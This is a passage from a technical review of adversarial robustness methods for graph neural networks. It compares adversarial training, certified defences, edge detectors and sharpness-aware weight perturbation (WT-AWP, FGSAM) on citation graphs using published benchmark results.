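These results are averages over only three random splits. The experiments use 2,110 nodes from Citeseer, so each test set has about 211, and a single node changes accuracy by almost half a percentage point. GPRGNN's 24.8-point gain over the standard GCN has a standard error of 4.2 points. In another comparison in the paper, the adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 64.6% under this attack instead of 70.1%, but the standard GCN also scored lower, at 41.7%, so the gain was still about 23 points. The advantage over a GCN looks reliable, but differences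 of a few points between defences do not.

### What the adversarial step adds

The main results compare standard models without self-training to adversarially trained models with it. Self-training no longer leaks the test nodes, so the gain is legitimate, but part of it still comes from having more labels. An appendix includes models with self-training alone, so the two contributions can be separated. The figures are accuracies under LR-BCD with a 25% budget.

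| Model and training | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard | 45.3 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 52.8 |
| GCN, self-training | 54.5 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial | 56.2 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| GPRGNN, standard | 50.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 54.0 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 63.7 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial | 70.1 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 74.7 |

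For the GCN, the adversarial step adds between 1.0 and 3.6 points, much less than self-training does. For GPRGNN, it adds 6.4 points on Citeseer, 2.4 on Cora, 8.9 on Cora-ML and 12.9 on Pubmed. The Cora gain is about the size of the standard error, while the Pubmed gain is several times larger. These results support the claim that adversarial training needs a model that can adapt. Training against altered edges accounts for only about a quarter of the headline 24.8-point gain on Citeseer.

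The effect of adversarial training is easier to isolate on ogbn-arxiv, because all its training nodes have labels and self-training doesn't apply. With LR-BCD changing 10% of the edges, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.5%. Under PR-BCD with the same budget, the same training lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4%, and a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD did worse still, at 44.4%. Accuracy on the clean graph also dropped by one to two points. APPNP, whose coefficients are fixed, gained more under LR-BCD, rising from 48.4% to 54.0%, but lost 2.4 points on the clean graph.

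Gosch and colleagues used a training budget of 5% for these figures. They suspect the structure of the larger graph explains the difference, since changing even 1% or 2% of its edges does a lot of damage. The large gains on small citation graphs don't carry over to this one, and a flexible filter isn't always the best choice.

### Attacks built for the defended model

A defence can look strong because the attack targeted a different model. An adaptive attack uses the gradients and other details of the defended model. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran adaptive edge attacks on a range of defences using Cora-ML and Citeseer. Only three, including Soft Median, clearly improved on an undefended GCN. As the attacks were allowed to change more edges, even these three became less accurate than an MLP, which ignores edges and so isn't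 affected by edge attacks.

Gosch and colleagues also attack each model directly, so their figures don't have this weakness, but they mostly test a model against the family of attacks it trained on. Switching between PR-BCD and LR-BCD makes little difference on Citeseer. Under PR-BCD, a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD gains 22.9 points over the standard GCN, compared with 26.3 for one trained against PR-BCD. Under the older PGD attack with a 25% budget, adversarial training raises GPRGNN's accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%. The protection isn't specific to one search algorithm, although all three attacks search with gradients.

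The main comparison doesn't include an MLP, which would have been a useful baseline because a model can also resist edge attacks by making little use of edges.

### Guarantees from randomised graphs

Testing a model against a finite set of attacks can't rule out a stronger attack, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certified accuracy. They made 100,000 random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01. The model classified the nodes in every copy, and each node took the class with the most votes. If the vote is lopsided enough, a statistical calculation guarantees that a given number of edge changes can't change the winning class. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that are classified correctly and covered by this guarantee.

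On Citeseer, the standard GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7% for up to three added edges and 4.8% for up to five deleted edges. Soft Median reached about 62% for each, and the GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD reached 69.1% and 69.8%. The guarantee covers the vote over random copies of the graph, not the model's single prediction on the original.

The randomisation also favours models that use edges sparingly. With 2,110 nodes, an addition probability of 0.01 gives each node about 21 random neighbours, while the deletions leave an average node with only 1.4 of its 3.5 real ones. A GCN averages over this mostly random neighbourhood, and its accuracy falls to 38.3% even before any attack. On Cora, the GPRGNN trained without per-node limits has the highest certified accuracy for three additions, 74.8%, compared with 67.5% for the version trained with those limits. Training without the limits is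 the same kind of training that led the model to suppress its neighbours' influence. The certificates therefore confirm that these models tolerate bad edges, but not that they still make good use of genuine ones.

### Can altered edges teach the wrong lesson?

In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to any training on altered edges. Such adversarial training pushes the model's prediction for a node with altered surroundings in the graph towards the distribution of labels that is correct for the same node features with the original surroundings.

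If the attack has replaced most of a node's neighbours, so that Ŝ indicates another class, the model learns to predict the node's original label from neighbours that normally indicate the other class. It may then do the same for unaltered nodes.

The objection is strongest when the only limit is on the whole graph. Li and colleagues themselves suggest limiting changes to each node or edge as a feasible remedy, and LR-BCD provides limits of this kind. The results on clean graphs fit this view. On Cora, GPRGNN scored 81.8% with standard training, 82.4% after training with limits per node and 79.9% after training without them. If models trained with local limits still learned many wrong lessons, their clean accuracy should have been lower. The differences are small, though, and the drop on Squirrel suggests that the effect on clean accuracy depends on the graph.

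Li and colleagues' method, GOOD-AT, uses adversarial edges to train detectors instead of the classifier. It first trains a GCN on the clean graph and freezes it, so the GCN never has to fit altered neighborhoods. It then runs PGD up to 20 times to produce sets of harmful edges, and trains one detector on each set to tell them from the original edges. Each detector takes as input the GCN's outputs and the raw features for the two nodes that an edge joins. At test time, GOOD-AT removes any edge that at least one detector flags, and the GCN classifies nodes using the remaining graph. Because the method can only remove edges, it can't restore one that the attacker deleted.

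On Cora, with PGD changing 15% of the edges, an ordinary GCN scored 66.4% and GOOD-AT scored 81.6%. Li and colleagues then designed two attacks that use knowledge of the detectors. One discards any edge change that a detector would catch, and the other penalises such changes during the search. These attacks reduced GOOD-AT's accuracy to 76.5% and 78.6%.

In the first case GOOD-AT removes none of the added edges and is effectively an ordinary GCN, yet it scores ten points higher than the GCN did under the original attack. From this, Li and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, a trade-off in which edges that look normal enough to escape detection also do less harm. A better attack might weaken this hypothesis, because the first attack filters its flips only after the search, and the second oddly does less damage even though it takes the detectors into account throughout.

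These tests are transductive, which is a particular problem for a detector because it trains on the test nodes' original edges as examples of normal edges and could partly memorise them. Li and colleagues found that GOOD-AT still outperformed the other defences in an inductive version, with the test nodes removed from training. Their main comparison covers seven defences but not the adversarially trained GPRGNN, so it doesn't show which use of adversarial edges is better.

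### Cutting off unlikely neighbours

GPRGNN's coefficients apply to the whole graph, so if training lowers the influence of neighbours, it does so for genuine neighbours as well as those an attacker has connected. Hou and colleagues' RUNG architecture instead adjusts the influence of each edge separately.

Many GNN layers can be seen as smoothing node representations, keeping them close to the original ones while reducing differences across edges. A GCN penalises the square of the difference y across an edge, so the most dissimilar neighbours have the most influence. Soft Median and similar defences in effect penalise y itself, so each edge has the same influence however large the difference. This limits the damage from one bad edge, but the damage from many bad edges still adds up. Hou and colleagues use this to explain why these defences fail when an attacker can change many edges.

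RUNG uses the penalty y − y²/(2γ) for differences below a threshold γ, and a constant γ/2 above it. (This γ is unrelated to GPRGNN's coefficients.) The slope of the penalty is 1 − y/γ below the threshold, so an edge's pull weakens as the difference grows and reaches zero at the threshold. With γ = 2, the slope is 0.75 at a difference of 0.5, 0.25 at 1.5, and 0 at 3. In a simulation with outliers, this estimator stayed near the true mean while the other two drifted away.

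The approach works best when bad edges join dissimilar nodes, as many harmful added edges do. Unlike adversarial training, it builds that assumption into the architecture. An attacker who knows the threshold can look for nodes just similar enough to keep some influence. On a heterophilous graph, genuine edges also often join very different nodes.

### Graph subspace energy

A later method keeps adversarial training but changes how it chooses the altered graph. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, start from the singular values of the adjacency matrix. These measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. The largest tend to reflect broad structure, such as communities, and the smaller ones finer detail. Graph subspace energy is the sum of the singular values within a chosen range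 of ranks.

Liu and colleagues observed that this energy rises as an attack changes more edges. They therefore look for a graph that raises both the model's loss and the energy. After each gradient step on the adjacency matrix, their algorithm adds a constant α to the singular values in the chosen range. A standard inequality limits the sum of the squared shifts of all n singular values to at most Δ, the number of changed entries. If every value shifts by α, then nα² ≤ Δ, so α should be at most √(Δ/n). For a 10% budget on Cora, this limit is about 0.6.

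This keeps the change roughly proportional to the budget, but the published algorithm does not enforce the budget exactly or convert the result into whole edges. The model trains on a matrix of fractional connections, as in Xu and colleagues' method.

The inductive results below are accuracies in per cent with a 25% budget, averaged over ten runs.

| Model and training | Cora, LR-BCD | Cora, PR-BCD | Citeseer, LR-BCD | Citeseer, PR-BCD |
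|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 48.2 |
| GCN, against LR-BCD | 62.3 | 59.9 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| GPRGNN, against LR-BCD | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| GPRGNN, random graphs with high energy | 73.3 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| GPRGNN, subspace energy | 73.4 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 68.1 |

Subspace energy improves on earlier adversarial training by about four to five points in each column. Faster versions that approximate the singular values do even better against PR-BCD, reaching 76.3% on Cora and 73.1% on Citeseer. The advantage disappears on larger graphs. Under LR-BCD on Pubmed, the approximate version and ordinary adversarial training both score 69.3%. On WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, the new method is slightly behind under both attacks.

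For the fourth row, Liu and colleagues generated altered graphs at random and trained on the one with the highest energy, without using gradients to find harmful edges. This matched or beat adversarial training with LR-BCD in all but one column, where it trailed by 0.3 points. Training on varied damaged graphs may therefore provide much of the benefit, without closely approximating the worst case. Training on random graphs without selecting for energy would show how much this selection matters, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

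The rerun also gives mixed evidence for robust diffusion. On Citeseer, the adversarially trained GCN beats GPRGNN under LR-BCD, whereas Gosch and colleagues found GPRGNN almost 14 points ahead. On Cora-ML, the GCN also beats GPRGNN, 71.4% to 68.9%, and APPNP beats both with 74.6%. GPRGNN keeps its lead on Cora, Pubmed and WikiCS.

The two groups' attacks may differ in strength. The standard GCN scores 67.5% on Cora-ML under Liu and colleagues' LR-BCD attack, compared with 48.5% in the earlier paper. Random splits probably explain only part of this 19-point difference. A weaker attack would reduce the standard GCN's accuracy less, so a good defence would have less accuracy to recover.

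Liu and colleagues also report gains in clean accuracy. For GPRGNN on Citeseer, they list a rise from 63.6% to 76.5%, but the standard model reaches 74.4% in their main comparison. That baseline is closer to what Gosch and colleagues measured, and it implies a gain of about two points.

### What theory says about new graphs

Theory could help explain why robustness on training nodes carries over poorly to new ones. For edge attacks on a GCN that normalises by degree, Cao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the expected gap between adversarial loss on training data and on new data is at most of the order

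(ηKC)^T · [ 2αε/(d + 1) + KC/n ]

Here η is the learning rate, K the number of layers, T the number of weight updates and n the number of training nodes. The constant α measures how sharply the loss gradient changes with the filter, d is the smallest number of neighbours of any node, and C combines several other constants, including the size of the weights. The attack budget ε limits the changes in any one row of the adjacency matrix, so it applies per node, like the local budget in LR-BCD.

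Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows, so more labelled nodes can't bring this bound down to zero while the attacker has a budget. Cao and colleagues recommend normalised filters and denser graphs because a larger d reduces the first term. In citation graphs some nodes have a single neighbour, so d is 1, the factor 2/(d + 1) equals 1, and this benefit disappears.

The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. If ηKC is 1.1, 200 updates multiply the bracket by about 190 million. The bound also concerns only the gap between training and test performance, so a model that does equally badly on both would satisfy it. In practice, it is useful for identifying what to control, such as the size of the weights, the depth and the change allowed at each node. The experiments in the main paper test only feature attacks.

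### When the training graph is already damaged

All the adversarial training described so far assumes that the defender starts with a clean graph. It searches for the worst graph near the training graph. If an attacker has already poisoned the training graph, the search starts from the poisoned graph instead of the clean one, and self-training and validation also rely on the altered edges.

In principle, adversarial training might still give some protection against poisoning. If the training budget is at least as large as the attacker's, the original graph is among the perturbed graphs that training allows, so a model with a low worst-case loss would also have a low loss on the original graph. But the search only approximates the worst case, so this isn't guaranteed. Gosch and colleagues design and test their method for evasion, so their results are not evidence of protection against poisoning.

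Li and colleagues don't use GOOD-AT against poisoning, because the defender has no clean graph to train an accurate GNN on. They use a form of self-training instead. An MLP, which ignores the edges, predicts labels for the test nodes, and the method keeps the most confident predictions in each class. It then cuts the edges between training and test nodes and trains a GNN on the test part of the graph with these labels.

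The defence exploits the tendency of existing attacks to change edges that touch training nodes. In experiments on Cora, training nodes made up 10% of the graph, and 19% of the original edges touched at least one of them. When Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, changed 5% of the edges, 99% of its changes touched a training node, leaving the edges between test nodes almost clean. On a measure that combines accuracy across attack budgets, the defence scored roughly three to five times as high as the other defences.

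An attacker who knows about this defence can spread the changes across the graph instead of concentrating them around the training nodes. Li and colleagues found that this makes Metattack less harmful to an undefended GCN. With 20% of the edges changed, the GCN's accuracy was 66.8% when the changes were spread out and 60.3% when they were concentrated.

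## What does perturbing the weights do, and how does WT-AWP work?

Weight perturbation alters the model's weights and leaves the graph unchanged. Each training step searches for nearby weights at which the model has a higher loss on the training nodes, then updates the weights to lower the loss there. The aim is a flat minimum, around which the loss rises slowly. The main version for GNNs is weighted truncated adversarial weight perturbation (WT-AWP), which Wu and colleagues released in 2022 and published at AAAI in 2023.

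### Why look for a flat minimum?

Suppose a model has a single weight and its training loss has two minima. At a distance d from the first, the loss is 0.10 + 25d². At a distance d from the second, it is 0.15 + d². Ordinary training favours the first minimum because its loss is lower. But the loss on unseen nodes follows a slightly different curve. If that curve is the training curve shifted by 0.2, the loss on unseen nodes is 1.10 at the first minimum and 0.19 at the second.

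Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) builds this preference into training by replacing the loss at W with the highest loss within a radius ρ:

min over W of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(W + δ) ]

With ρ = 0.2, the objective is 1.10 at the first minimum and 0.19 at the second, so minimizing it favors the second, flatter minimum. The objective equals the ordinary loss L(W) plus a sharpness term, max L(W + δ) − L(W).

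AWP was first added to adversarial training on images, where it perturbs inputs and weights together. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes an adversarially trained network that correctly labelled 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. This gap widened during training as the loss surface around the weights became sharper. Adding AWP raised the best test accuracy under attack from 52.8% to 55.4%.

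*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed almost the same objective to improve accuracy on clean data. Neither sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) nor Wu and colleagues' version of AWP perturbs the inputs, so the two methods are very close. The main difference is that SAM usually sets one radius for all the weights together, while Wu and colleagues give each layer its own radius, ρ‖Wᵢ‖, in proportion to the size of its weights.

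### One gradient step in weight space

As in GraphAT, a straight-line approximation gives the worst direction, which is the gradient. For layer i with gradient gᵢ, the perturbation at full length is

δᵢ = ρ‖Wᵢ‖ · gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖

If the gradient is already shorter than the radius, Wu and colleagues use it as it is. The model then computes a second gradient at W + δ and applies it to the original weights:

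W ← W − τ · ∇L(W + δ)

where τ is the learning rate. The exact gradient of the objective would also account for how δ changes with W, but that requires second derivatives. Wu and colleagues leave this part out because Foret and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to the trained models.

On the three-node path, lowering the model's weight raises the loss at node 2. With ρ = 0.5, a full-length perturbation therefore halves the weight, and node 2's score drops from 0.2 to 0.1. A training step using the gradient at this point raises the weight, which moves the score away from the boundary.

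The one-step version doesn't penalize sharp minima in quite the way the exact objective does. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero, so the perturbation is zero and the AWP loss equals the ordinary loss. Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of the ordinary loss remains a local minimum of the one-step AWP loss. They present this as reassuring, but it holds for sharp minima as well as flat ones.

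The preference for flatness must therefore come from how training approaches a minimum. In the one-weight example, the gradient at a small distance d from the sharp minimum is 50d. The perturbation moves the weight to a distance of 51d, where the gradient is 2,550d. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update overshoots the minimum and lands 24.5d away on the other side, so training can't converge there. Ordinary gradient descent would have halved the distance. Near the flat minimum, the perturbed gradient is only 6d, so training converges.

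### Does a larger radius give a better guarantee?

Wu and colleagues support AWP with a bound on the loss over all nodes, including those without labels. Earlier bounds of this kind assume independent examples, which linked nodes are not, so they build on a result for groups of nodes within one graph. In simplified form, the bound holds with high probability and is

loss on all nodes ≤ (worst training loss within radius ρ) + h(‖W‖²/ρ²)

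where h increases with its argument. In words, a model does well on the whole graph if its training loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood that is large compared with the weights. The proof also assumes that adding random noise to the weights doesn't lower the average loss over all nodes. This assumption appears in the paper's appendix but not in the theorem's main statement.

Since h falls as ρ grows, Wu and colleagues infer that a larger ρ can tighten the bound and should improve generalisation. But the worst training loss cannot fall as ρ grows, because a larger radius includes every perturbation that a smaller one does. The sum of the two therefore falls only if the loss around the weights rises more slowly than h falls.

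The bound is also far too loose to guide the choice. The GCN that Wu and colleagues train on Cora has about 92,000 weights and roughly 270 training nodes. With a radius equal to the norm of the whole weight vector, the second term in the full formula exceeds 1,900, whereas guessing at random among Cora's seven classes gives a cross-entropy of about 1.9.

Experiments on images suggest that increasing the radius helps only up to a point. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the largest radius shown produced the flattest loss surface and the smallest gap between training and test robustness. But it also made the network harder to train, so accuracy under attack fell on both the training and test sets.

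### Why plain AWP fails on a GCN

Wu and colleagues found that plain AWP stops working when ρ is large. They first tested it on an artificial graph with two linearly separable classes of 100 nodes. A GCN trained with AWP reached 97% accuracy at ρ = 0.5, the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 69% at ρ = 1.5 and to about 50%, no better than guessing, at ρ = 2.5. At both of these larger values, the loss barely changed during training.

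Their explanation starts with the size of the weights. A perturbation can make each layer's weights up to 1 + ρ times as large, and the effects multiply across layers. In a two-layer GCN with ρ = 2.5, the logits (the class scores before the softmax) can grow by a factor of 3.5², or about 12. If the correct class leads by 3 before the perturbation, the softmax gives the other class a probability of 4.7%, and the gradient is proportional to that probability. If the perturbation increases the lead to 37, the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient practically vanishes.

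Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because it shrinks the gradient only for nodes that the perturbed model classifies correctly. When a model is confidently wrong, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits stays large, and AWP searches for perturbations that make the model wrong. The failed models' prediction scores on the artificial graph were also close to zero, whereas saturation should produce extreme scores.

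The objective may be another cause. When ρ is at least 1, the permitted perturbations include one that cancels a layer's weights completely. A GCN without biases then gives every class the same score, so its loss equals that of a random guess. The exact worst-case loss therefore can't fall below this level for any weights. Setting all the weights to zero reaches this level, because the perturbation radius shrinks to zero with them, so a model that has learned nothing is an optimum of the exact AWP objective.

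With ρ = 20, Wu and colleagues found that gradients vanished from about epoch 20 on Cora and Citeseer, and from about epoch 80 on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs. This fits both explanations, since the gradients of a two-layer network also vanish when all its weights are zero. AWP can also fail at radii below 1, which the second explanation doesn't cover.

### Truncation and weighting

WT-AWP makes two changes. Truncation perturbs only some of the layers. In a two-layer GCN, Wu and colleagues perturb the first layer and leave the last alone, so at ρ = 2.5 the logits can grow by a factor of 3.5 instead of 12. Weighting multiplies the sharpness term by a number λ between 0 and 1:

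L(W) + λ · [max L(W + δ) − L(W)] = λ · max L(W + δ) + (1 − λ) · L(W)

The plain loss provides a useful gradient even when the perturbed loss does not. It also penalises a model whose weights are zero for failing to fit the labels.

Each training step of WT-AWP works as follows:

1. Compute the training loss and its gradient at the current weights.
2. Use the first layer's gradient to build a perturbation no longer than ρ‖W₁‖.
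3. Compute the gradient for both layers again, with the first layer perturbed.
4. Update both layers with λ times the perturbed gradient plus 1 − λ times the plain gradient.

WT-AWP uses the plain gradient from the first step twice, so it needs only two passes through the network per update, the same as SAM. Wu and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, which is reasonable for graphs with a few thousand nodes, but two passes take about twice as long as one.

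### Which change matters more?

The table shows accuracy on Cora, in per cent, for a GCN with different radii. Ordinary training gives 84.14%.

| Training | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2.5 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 84.23 | 41.19 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| Truncation alone | 84.23 | 82.45 | 60.29 | 29.51 | 29.19 |
| Weighting alone, λ = 0.5 | 84.20 | 84.63 | 84.32 | 83.98 | 83.62 |
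| Both, λ = 0.5 | 84.09 | 84.93 | 85.06 | 84.94 | 84.67 |
| Both, λ = 0.7 | 84.15 | 85.00 | 85.16 | 84.99 | 84.66 |

Weighting matters more than truncation, which on its own delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. This is expected if cancelling the first layer's weights is enough to wipe out the predictions. The repeated 29.18%, with almost no variation between runs, suggests that the failed models assign every node to the largest class. Once weighting prevents the collapse, truncation also helps, adding 0.74 points at λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1.

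The choice of layer also matters. When Wu and colleagues perturbed only the last layer, with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, accuracy fell to 78.00%, and no setting gave a meaningful gain over ordinary training. Using five gradient steps instead of one to find the worst perturbation didn't help either, and the best result was 84.99%.

None of the methods improves accuracy at ρ = 0.1. Gains appear only when the perturbation's norm can reach at least half the norm of the layer's weights, and they peak when it can reach the full norm (ρ = 1). The useful radii for images were between 0.001 and 0.005, so the best radius for the GCN is at least 200 times as large. At that radius, a perturbation can cancel all of a layer's weights, so it is hard to describe the allowed perturbations as a small neighbourhood around a minimum.

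### Clean accuracy over 200 runs

Wu and colleagues tested three backbones on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. The third backbone, PPNP, first predicts from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions over the graph with a form of PageRank. Polblogs has 1,222 blogs in two classes and no node features. Each result is the average of 200 runs, with 10 random starting points for each of 20 random splits. Each split uses 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

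| Backbone | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.14 ± 0.61 | 73.44 ± 1.35 | 95.04 ± 0.66 |
| GCN with WT-AWP | 85.16 ± 0.44 | 74.48 ± 1.04 | 95.26 ± 0.51 |
| GAT | 84.13 ± 0.79 | 73.71 ± 1.23 | 94.93 ± 0.51 |
| GAT with WT-AWP | 85.13 ± 0.51 | 74.73 ± 1.07 | 95.12 ± 0.48 |
| PPNP | 85.56 ± 0.46 | 74.50 ± 1.06 | 95.18 ± 0.42 |
| PPNP with WT-AWP | 86.13 ± 0.43 | 75.64 ± 0.95 | 95.36 ± 0.37 |

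The gain is about one point on Citeseer for every backbone, and about one point on Cora for GCN and GAT. On Polblogs it is about 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues report that all the gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test probably overstates the certainty because runs on the same split aren't independent. If only the 20 splits count as independent, the GCN's gain is roughly six standard errors on Cora and nearly three on Citeseer, but only about one on Polblogs. Comparing the methods split by split could give a clearer result.

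These tests are much more thorough than the single runs reported for GraphAT, although WT-AWP did less well in the 2025 comparison by Yang and colleagues. The settings for λ and ρ vary by dataset, and the Cora result uses the best pair in the grid. Choosing the best pair makes little difference, since many neighbouring settings score within 0.3 points of it.

WT-AWP also improved a GCN that classifies whole graphs. Averaged over ten starting points, its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.5% on a set of proteins and from 72.4% to 75.8% on IMDB-Binary, a set of social networks.

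### Is flatness the reason for the gains?

As evidence that WT-AWP finds flat minima, Wu and colleagues plot the loss along ten random directions from the trained weights. The loss curve is flatter for WT-AWP than for ordinary training or AWP with a small radius. But the steps have the same length for every model, so a model with larger weights can look flatter just because each step is smaller relative to its weights. The earlier image study avoided this by scaling each direction to the size of the weights. Loss along random directions is also weak evidence about the worst case. In the image study, random perturbations needed a radius of 1 to flatten the loss surface as much as adversarial ones did with 0.005.

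Researchers disagree about whether flatness improves generalisation. Rescaling two layers in opposite directions, for example, can greatly change a network's measured sharpness without affecting its predictions. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites experiments in which sharper minima often generalised better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can generalise poorly even in smooth convex problems, which are much simpler than training neural networks.

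SAM can also help for reasons other than flatness. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) describes a case in which SAM generalises perfectly although one of the flattest solutions generalises poorly. In the experiments of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), SAM often increased several measures of sharpness. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) argues that the existing generalisation bound can't explain SAM's success, and that the cause is probably some other quantity that sometimes correlates with sharpness.

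This dispute leaves it unclear why WT-AWP improves accuracy. The method may simply act as a strong regulariser. In one comparison on Cora, its final training loss was higher than that of ordinary training, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to WT-AWP reaching a different, flatter minimum. They didn't test random weight noise of the same size, which would help to show whether the adversarial direction matters.

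### Does WT-AWP protect against attacks?

WT-AWP doesn't change any edges during training, but Wu and colleagues tested it against three edge attacks. PGD and Metattack use gradients to choose their changes. DICE deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes, so it needs the labels but no model. The table gives a GCN's percentage accuracy, first with ordinary training and then with WT-AWP.

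| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 → 84.7 | 73.0 → 74.0 | 95.1 → 95.2 |
| PGD, poisoning, 5% | 81.3 → 82.7 | 72.0 → 73.7 | 85.2 → 85.7 |
| Metattack, poisoning, 5% | 78.6 → 79.1 | 69.2 → 70.5 | 79.7 → 80.7 |
| DICE, poisoning, 5% | 82.6 → 83.9 | 71.9 → 73.7 | 90.1 → 90.3 |
| PGD, evasion, 10% | 77.2 → 77.9 | 68.5 → 69.0 | 72.9 → 75.1 |
| DICE, evasion, 10% | 81.9 → 82.9 | 71.2 → 73.1 | 87.5 → 87.7 |

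WT-AWP is more accurate than the ordinary GCN in every cell of the table, but much of its lead exists before the attack. On Cora, Metattack lowers the GCN's accuracy by 5.1 points and the WT-AWP model's by 5.6, so WT-AWP remains more accurate but is no more resistant to the attack. The clearest evidence of protection is on Polblogs, where WT-AWP's lead grows from about 0.2 points to 2.2 under the PGD evasion attack. On Citeseer, its lead grows from one point to almost two under DICE.

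WT-AWP can also be combined with defences that clean up the graph. GCNSVD, for example, replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns. On Polblogs after Metattack, the plain GCN scored 79.7%, GCNSVD scored 91.8%, and GCNSVD with WT-AWP scored 92.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from GCNSVD.

The attacks may also have been weak. In the poisoning tests, Wu and colleagues generated the altered graph with a victim model and then trained a new model on it. They used default settings from a software library and don't describe attacks adapted to WT-AWP or to the other defences. One result suggests a poor match between attack and defence. With WT-AWP, SimPGCN, a GNN that preserves similarities between node features, scored 83.4% on clean Cora and 83.5% on the graph PGD had poisoned.

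The evasion attacks do target the model under test, according to the paper's general description, but PGD did less damage than in earlier work. Changing 10% of the edges on Cora lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 7 points in this paper and by almost 15 in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Having twice as many training labels may explain part of the difference. In some tests, Wu and colleagues also chose different values of λ and ρ for different attacks, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

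Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks. Wu and colleagues computed them from a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the data, as Gosch and colleagues later did. On Cora and Citeseer, WT-AWP increased the share of nodes with a guaranteed correct prediction at every size of feature change tested. For edge changes, the guarantees were about the same with and without it. The strongest evidence that WT-AWP improves robustness is therefore for feature changes, whereas all the attacks in the table change edges.

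### Making SAM cheaper on graphs

The second pass through the network is expensive on large graphs, mainly because of message passing, the step that averages over neighbours. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Graph Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Enhancing and Accelerating Few-Shot Node Classification*, avoid most of this cost. Their method, FGSAM, finds the perturbation with the full GNN but computes the perturbed loss with the same weights and no message passing, which turns the model into an MLP. It also reuses the GNN's gradient from the first pass, so the weight update still draws on the edges:

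min over W of [ λ · L_GNN(W) + L_MLP(W + δ) ]

Here λ can be any non-negative number. A faster version, FGSAM+, does the full calculation only every k steps and reuses the parts of the gradient that change slowly in between.

Luo and colleagues designed the method for few-shot classification, in which a model trains on classes with many labels and must then recognise new classes from three or five labelled nodes each. The table shows results on ogbn-arxiv for two few-shot models, Meta-GCN and GPN. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over four tasks, and times are for 200 rounds of training. Adam is the standard optimiser.

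| Training | Meta-GCN accuracy | Time (s) | GPN accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 7.7 |
| SAM | 41.7 | 82.5 | 48.7 | 16.0 |
| FGSAM | 42.4 | 42.5 | 52.9 | 8.6 |
| FGSAM+ | 43.9 | 22.1 | 52.9 | 4.7 |

SAM doubles the training time and doesn't reliably improve accuracy. FGSAM takes slightly longer than Adam, and FGSAM+ takes little more than half as long, yet both are more accurate than SAM. This is surprising because leaving out message passing should make the second step worse.

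Luo and colleagues suggest that SAM's inner maximisation overpowers the minimisation when both use the same model. They found that SAM had difficulty converging at large radii, as plain AWP does, while FGSAM+ converged at every radius they tried. Using two models may therefore help partly as weighting does in WT-AWP, by keeping the gradient useful when the perturbation is large. But FGSAM no longer minimises the GNN's own worst-case loss, so its success is weak evidence that the benefit comes from flat minima of the GNN.

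SAM barely helped on standard node classification, raising a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 88.36% to 88.42%, and FGSAM left it unchanged. These experiments used 48% of the nodes for training, compared with 10% in the tests of WT-AWP, so weight perturbation may help more when labels are scarce. Across nine graphs, the GCN averaged 64.1% with Adam, 64.5% with SAM and 65.7% with FGSAM. Much of FGSAM's gain came from Cornell, a heterophilous graph of web pages, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.3%. Cornell has only 183 nodes, so each test set contains about 37. Luo and colleagues also added random noise to features and edges at test time, but they didn't test an adversarial attack.

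### Sharpness under distribution shift

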